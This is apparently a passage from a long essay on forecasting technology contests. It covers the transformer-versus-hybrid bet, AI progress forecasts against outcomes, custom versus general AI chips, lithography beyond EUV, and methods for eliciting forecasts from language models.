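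The calculation assumes that the 194 contests are independent, but contests within an industry aren't. A fall in the price of lithium could decide a dozen battery contests at once. If contests come in groups of ten, and the forecaster's successes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many contests, or about 370. Spreading them over many industries also makes it harder to score well by luck, since Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can top a benchmark by betting everything on one scenario that happens to come true.

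Every forecaster would answer on the same day. The entrants should include a model with search, the same model without it, a panel of specialists, and a rule that the current leader stays ahead. That rule may be hard to beat over a year or two, and a model that can't beat it is no more useful than a sales chart. The tester should also name one system in advance as the main entrant, because if twenty systems were all guessing independently, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one passed.

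The tester would then store the forecasts, the exact version of each model, and the pages each model read. At FutureSearch's rate, 370 questions would take four to seven million pages. That is manageable, since the company has already stored about 15 million for 1,500 questions. Later models could use the stored pages to attempt the same questions, as long as the models were released before the outcomes were known. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, is also designed to be both live and replayable.

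Publishing the forecasts immediately could influence buyers and therefore the outcomes. The tester could instead publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file of forecasts, and release the file later. Changing even one forecast would change the code, so anyone could check that the released file was the original.

Forecasts stored in early 2027 for contests ending by late 2028 could be scored in about two years. They would cover short contests between products already on sale, where incumbents have little time to improve and few newcomers can appear. The tester could also store forecasts for some ten-year contests on the same day, but there would be too few to measure skill, and their outcomes wouldn't be known until 2037.

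## What can be forecast about the open contests in AI and computing?

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the record "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will. The same wording appears in *Is attention all you need?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold. With less than four weeks left, the outcome depends mostly on what "Transformer-like" means.

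### Transformers, state-space models and hybrids

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens and combines them using *attention*. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A word late in a contract can therefore draw directly on a definition from page one. But the number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 5 billion for 100,000. The model also has to keep every earlier key and value in memory.

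A *state-space model* keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. It updates the table at each token t:

S(t) = S(t − 1) · A(t) + v(t) · B(t).

Here v is the token's value, A controls how much of the old table is kept, and B controls where the new value goes. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but because the table has a fixed size, it gradually loses details from much earlier in the text.

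The two designs are closely related. If A leaves the old table unchanged and B is the token's key, the table becomes a running sum of each value multiplied by its key. Reading it with a query then gives a weighted sum of all earlier values. This is called linear attention, and it is attention without the step that makes the weights add to one. *Priming* (2026) describes state-space models as a strict generalisation of linear attention, so there is no natural boundary between the two designs.

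A *hybrid* model uses a few full attention layers for exact recall and layers that need less computation for the rest. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a hybrid with 397 billion weights. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026) called its mixed design "the big architectural bet". According to Raschka's *Hybrid attention*, Ling 2.5, with about a trillion weights, also keeps full attention in only a minority of its layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use a state-space layer called Mamba-2. Another hybrid, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out that autumn, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026).

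Hybrids also do well in direct comparisons. In a controlled test with eight billion weights, a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs, according to *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026). *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that the hybrid predicted words better on average, especially words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. The transformer did as well, and sometimes better, when the next word repeated something earlier in the text or closed an open bracket.

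But hybrids don't suit every job. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of several hybrids, with full attention in every fourth layer, for a model that completes code inside a programmer's editor. All of them were much slower than a pure transformer on short texts, because updating the table takes more arithmetic than attention when there is little text to look back on, and because the standard software for running models was less well tuned for the new layers. Better software could fix only the second problem, so short and long texts may end up with different winners.

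### Does a hybrid count as a transformer?

Forecasters have given the wager very different odds. In October 2025, the 19 forecasters on a Metaculus question (2024) gave a 98 percent chance that transformer models will lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, up from 90 percent earlier. On Manifold, the price was 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

A disagreement about the word "transformer" could produce a gap of this size. As an invented example, suppose everyone agrees that the leading model on the day has a 55 percent chance of being a pure transformer, a 40 percent chance of being a hybrid and a 5 percent chance of being something else. If the judges have a 90 percent chance of counting a hybrid as a transformer, the chance of a yes is 55 + 0.9 × 40 = 91 percent. If that chance is only 20 percent, the chance of a yes is 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 63 percent. Two people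 who agree about the technology would then differ by 28 points. Studying the 5 percent could change the answer by at most 5 points, so a forecaster would do better to ask Frankle and Rush whether a hybrid counts.

This doesn't prove that definitions caused the real gap. The Metaculus title uses "transformer models", which sounds stricter than "Transformer-like", so the wording alone should have made the Metaculus forecast lower. Slow-moving play money doesn't explain the gap well either, because anyone who was 98 percent sure in April could have bought at 64 and expected a gain of about half in nine months. More likely, the two groups read similar words differently, or one of them was wrong about the technology.

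Traders on Manifold argued about the rule. When one asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, another answered that a combination qualifies if the parts added to the transformer wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. Whether state-space layers meet that test is debatable. A third trader reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and being told that they count as long as the sub-networks are transformers.

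Other questions use different rules. Under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model counts as a transformer if it combines tokens mostly through attention layers, including linear attention. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.) Qwen3.5 would pass, because its less compute-intensive layers are a form of linear attention. A model made mostly of Mamba-2 layers probably wouldn't, though the mathematics is nearly the same. That question stood at 44 percent. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, at 63 percent with ten traders, lists the parts a transformer-like model must have but lets the person who wrote the question choose the best model.

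Frankle looks very likely to win. All the large hybrids above still contain attention layers, and a judge would have to exclude these hybrids to rule for Rush. The main uncertainty is that the companies with the strongest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't publish their designs, so a judge may have to guess how the record holders are built.

### Will something replace large language models?

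The wager covers one part of today's AI systems. A bigger dispute is whether the whole approach of training ever larger language models on more data and computing power can reach AGI or needs a successor.

Yann LeCun, who developed neural networks that read cheques in the 1990s, expects another kind of deep learning system to replace language models. In talks since 2023 he has argued that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1 percent, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and under 1 percent for 5,000. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world will change, and that use those predictions to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and other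 methods.

LeCun's formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. But current models often check their own work and start again, and they have completed proofs far longer than 5,000 tokens. The most impressive example relied on an outside program to catch errors, but this is a weak defense of LeCun's forecast, because companies can go on attaching such programs, including proof checkers, to language models.

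Scott Alexander grants the sceptics their premise in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* and argues that AGI could still come soon. He uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t).

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9+3), or 25 percent. Deep learning, dated to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance as important as deep learning is 25 percent within about five years. People who think language models will be enough to reach AGI expect it on much the same schedule, so needing a new paradigm would delay AGI less than sceptics suppose.

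The rule is a crude base rate, and its answer depends almost entirely on which past events count as landmarks. Alexander's list also includes chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. The chance of another landmark would reach 25 percent in eight months if we count from 2024, but it would take almost twenty years if we count from the arrival of multi-layer networks in 1967.

Alexander expects two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries may be gone. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI is now starting to do some of the research. The second is that a new idea may take years to produce results, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He says most of that time went into building bigger computers, and that companies could now give a promising successor all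 the computing power it needs at once.

That last reply is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on computers being neutral, but today's computers and software suit the present approach. Mellum's engineers lost speed when they changed only some of a transformer's layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography came ten years late despite industry funding. But image recognition switched to neural networks within a year or so of AlexNet, because the graphics chips were already on sale. A successor could spread that fast if it runs well on existing chips, but probably not if it needs new ones.

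Alexander also thinks companies won't switch while larger language models keep improving, and that if progress stalls they will try the alternatives they already have until one works. As in other contests where the incumbent keeps improving, this favours the incumbent over the next few years. One Manifold trader sold a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to neglect new architectures and work on better training by trial and error.

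Hybrids complicate forecasts because they could be a step toward a different design. Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. In 2016, most experts saw it as a complement to those networks rather than a replacement, but in 2017 the transformer dropped the recurrent part. Now designers are adding recurrent layers back.

### Why forecasts of AI progress have run low

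Alexander advises extrapolating from current progress. Most forecasters have done this too cautiously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

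| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI finishes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
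| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median AI researcher, 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both benchmarks but still too low, and he gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the curves. When a low score improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in half a year, a forecaster who adds 2 points for each further half-year will expect 10 percent after eighteen more months, but the score will reach 32 percent if it keeps doubling.

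He also made a mistake about mathematics, assuming that a model could be good at hard problems with known answers and still be far from having new ideas. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem by December 2027. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one that year.

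In September OpenAI's agents found a proof for one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Euronews reported the result under the title *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

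 The 5 percent forecast therefore earned a yes-or-no Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

Forecasts about the Millennium Problems also depended heavily on the rule for counting a problem as solved. The question required the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to accept the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland therefore gave 2 percent for 2027 without having to judge the mathematics, as he explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

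| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in 2026 | Summer 2026 | AI solves a problem | Wrong since September |
| 27% by end of 2027, on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* | May 2026 | AI solves a problem; traders disputed how much human help is allowed | Probably yes |
| Median of December 2035, on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) | June 2026 | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Open |
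| 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 (Mayland) | Late 2025 | Clay Institute accepts a solution that AI found or substantially helped to find | Almost impossible for 2027; open for 2030 |

Mayland's 2 percent forecast will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems within about a year. His panel gave about 20 percent for 2030, and he suspected the question's detailed terms had lowered that number. Anyone who read it as an estimate of what AI could do would have been misled.

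Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem to explain, and they have a point, because the misses aren't independent. Faster progress after 2024 could have caused every miss in Todd's table, so five misses in the same direction may be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one. A good forecaster could make this error once through bad luck, but forecasters repeated it from one year to the next, after they had seen the faster trend.

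Not all forecasts have been too low. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, predicted very fast progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google measured. Todd also notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

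Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI can do on tests, and some have overestimated how soon it will do as well in ordinary work. This matters for technology contests because adoption decides the winner.

### General or custom chips?

AI companies can buy general chips, such as Nvidia's graphics chips, which run almost any program that repeats the same arithmetic on many numbers, or design custom ones, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, that leave out whatever their own models don't need. A custom chip can be cheaper to run and saves the company from paying a supplier's profit margin, but designing it costs a great deal up front. Suppose the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $5,000. The company breaks even at 100,000 chips. If it has installed only 60,000 when its researchers change to a model design that the chip handles badly, it has lost $200 million.

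The contest between custom and general chips therefore depends partly on the architecture contest. Custom chips can safely specialise if transformers stay much as they are, but general chips are the safer choice if designs keep changing.

Specialised chips have won some past contests against general ones and lost others. Bitcoin miners moved from graphics chips to custom ones around 2013 and never moved back, because the mining calculation doesn't change. In the 1980s several companies sold computers with processors built for the programming language Lisp, then popular in AI research. These computers lost to ordinary workstations, whose processors improved faster. AI today has features of both cases. Nearly every model multiplies large tables of numbers, as models did ten years ago, but the way designers arrange those multiplications changes every year.

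Companies make many claims about this contest, but published forecasts that give a probability, a date and a measure are hard to find. The categories are also blurred, because Nvidia's chips have become more specialised for AI and Google rents its TPUs to other companies.

### What comes after extreme ultraviolet light?

Lithography has an open contest again, and this time experts disagree about whether EUV will have a successor. According to Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, people at the industry's main conference in early 2026 asked whether EUV was the last wavelength.

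The main candidate is light of about 6.7 nanometres, half the wavelength of today's EUV. By the Rayleigh formula, with k₁ at 0.3, current machines with an NA of 0.33 can print lines of about 12 nanometres, and the newer ones with an NA of 0.55 can print about 7. Light of 6.7 nanometres would reach about 6 with the smaller NA. It would also halve the depth of focus, whereas raising the NA to 0.55 cuts it by almost two thirds. But today's mirrors work only near 13.5 nanometres, so the shorter wavelength would need new mirrors as well as new light sources, masks and resists. Hutcheson had regarded the idea almost as a joke, but he left the conference less sure. Another candidate, from the Norwegian company Lace Lithography, would print with beams of helium atoms. He thought both lacked most of the infrastructure they would need.

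*Lithography expert panel mulls the future of EUV* (Hogan 2024) reports that specialists on a 2024 panel disagreed about how long EUV would last. Mark Slezak, of the resist supplier JSR, expected another twenty years, because the previous kind of light had lasted far longer than anyone thought possible. Young Seog Kang of Samsung expected EUV to have a short life in memory chips, because every way to extend it would cost too much. He thought it could last much longer in logic chips, which have less regular patterns. Neither gave a probability, and both had a financial interest, since JSR sells materials for EUV and Samsung buys the machines.

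Slezak's base rate comes from a single case, but the record of earlier generations supports the same conclusion. In Adner and Kapoor's study, when a new machine needed new masks or resists and the old one was still improving, the new one took more than eleven years on average to overtake it, or never did. Light of 6.7 nanometres is in that position. ASML is still raising the NA of its EUV machines and working on k₁, and engineers think they can make better masks. A forecaster could reasonably give perhaps a one-in-twenty chance that anything but 13.5-nanometre light will print the finest layers of mass-produced chips in 2035. The list of outcomes for 2045 should be longer and include the possibility that nobody prints finer lines, because chip makers find it cheaper to stack chips or package several together, as Kang says some already do.

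### Putting the chip question to a model

The contest between general and custom chips illustrates well how to question a language model, because it has few contenders and should produce a numerical result within a few years.

A forecast first needs a rule for deciding which technology has won. A forecaster could ask whether general chips will make up more than half of the AI computing power sold worldwide in 2029, according to estimates from a named source, such as the research group Epoch AI, published by 30 June 2030. This is better than asking "Will custom chips win?", which has no answer. The rule also has to define a custom chip. It could be any chip whose designer runs most of the units in its own data centres, which settles how to classify rented TPUs. Mayland likewise began his forecast of the share of American taxi-app rides in self-driving cars by checking whether the official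 definition of "self-driving" might change before the deadline.

The forecaster can then list the outcomes: general chips have more than half, custom chips have more than half, or neither does, perhaps because a new kind of chip has taken a share. Before asking the model for any probabilities, the forecaster can ask it what is missing from the list.

The next step is to get a base rate, before the model searches the news. A forecaster can ask the model for past contests between general and specialised chips, with the winner of each, and check a few by hand. A fair list would include the Bitcoin and Lisp cases. A trend is another starting point. For the self-driving question, Mayland began with a share of 0.27 percent at the end of 2024 and assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. He then did a *pre-mortem*, imagining that his forecast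 had turned out wrong and asking why. A regulatory backlash after an accident could stop growth for a year, which would halve the 2030 share.

The next step is to ask the reverse question in a separate conversation. For example, a model might give 72 percent when asked whether general chips will keep their majority and 40 percent when asked whether they will lose it. The second answer implies a 60 percent chance that they keep it, so the average is 66 percent.

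Repeating both versions several times, and with a model from another company, tests whether the answer is stable. Alexander tried something similar when he asked whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system answered 7 percent, in five minutes and for $8, and Preseen's answered 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. Agreement like this shows that the answer is stable, but it could still be wrong because models share many errors, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

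The crowd's forecast is best brought in after the model has made its own, because a model that sees the crowd's number first may copy it, as GPT-4.5 did with market prices. A contest like this rarely has a busy prediction market, so a company might ask five chip specialists to each write down a number without conferring. If their median is 55 percent and the model's is 66, the company can ask both for their reasons and look for a fact that only one side took into account. If there is none, an average of about 60 percent is a sensible forecast. For questions about AI, there is a reason to give the specialists more weight, since both Todd and Alexander report that AI experts have beaten superforecasters on the subject.

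It also helps to decide what a forecast will change before asking for it. Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with computer checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He supports such a treaty and set the forecasts aside because the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to answer well. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

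### "If this, then what?"

A company choosing chips would rather ask a conditional question, such as how its costs will compare with its rivals' if it designs its own chips. When models did badly on such questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test, they didn't seem to fully understand what a condition is. The specialists Alexander consulted expect gradual rather than sudden improvement, and wouldn't guess whether current models are better or worse at conditional forecasting than an average clever person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer customers conditional forecasts.

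A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a buyer. Suppose half of AI companies are large and half are small. Whatever chips they use, large companies have a 70 percent chance of ending up with lower costs than their rivals, and small ones have a 30 percent chance. If 80 percent of the large companies and 20 percent of the small ones design their own chips, then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent of companies with custom chips end up with lower costs, compared with 38 percent of the others. A forecast based on those percentages would be correct, but a small company that designed its own chip because of it would still have a 30 percent chance of lower costs.

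The buyer needs to know what effect the decision would have. Alexander's specialists suggested that a model could estimate this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the decision. In the example, it would compare large companies with large ones and small companies with small ones, and find no difference. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human to forecast but not for a model. At least one company already does something like this, though no study shows how well it works.

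Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to check them. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to measure its effect, then compare that with the model's forecast. Game results may not carry over to chip markets, but they should show whether models can tell the three kinds of question apart.
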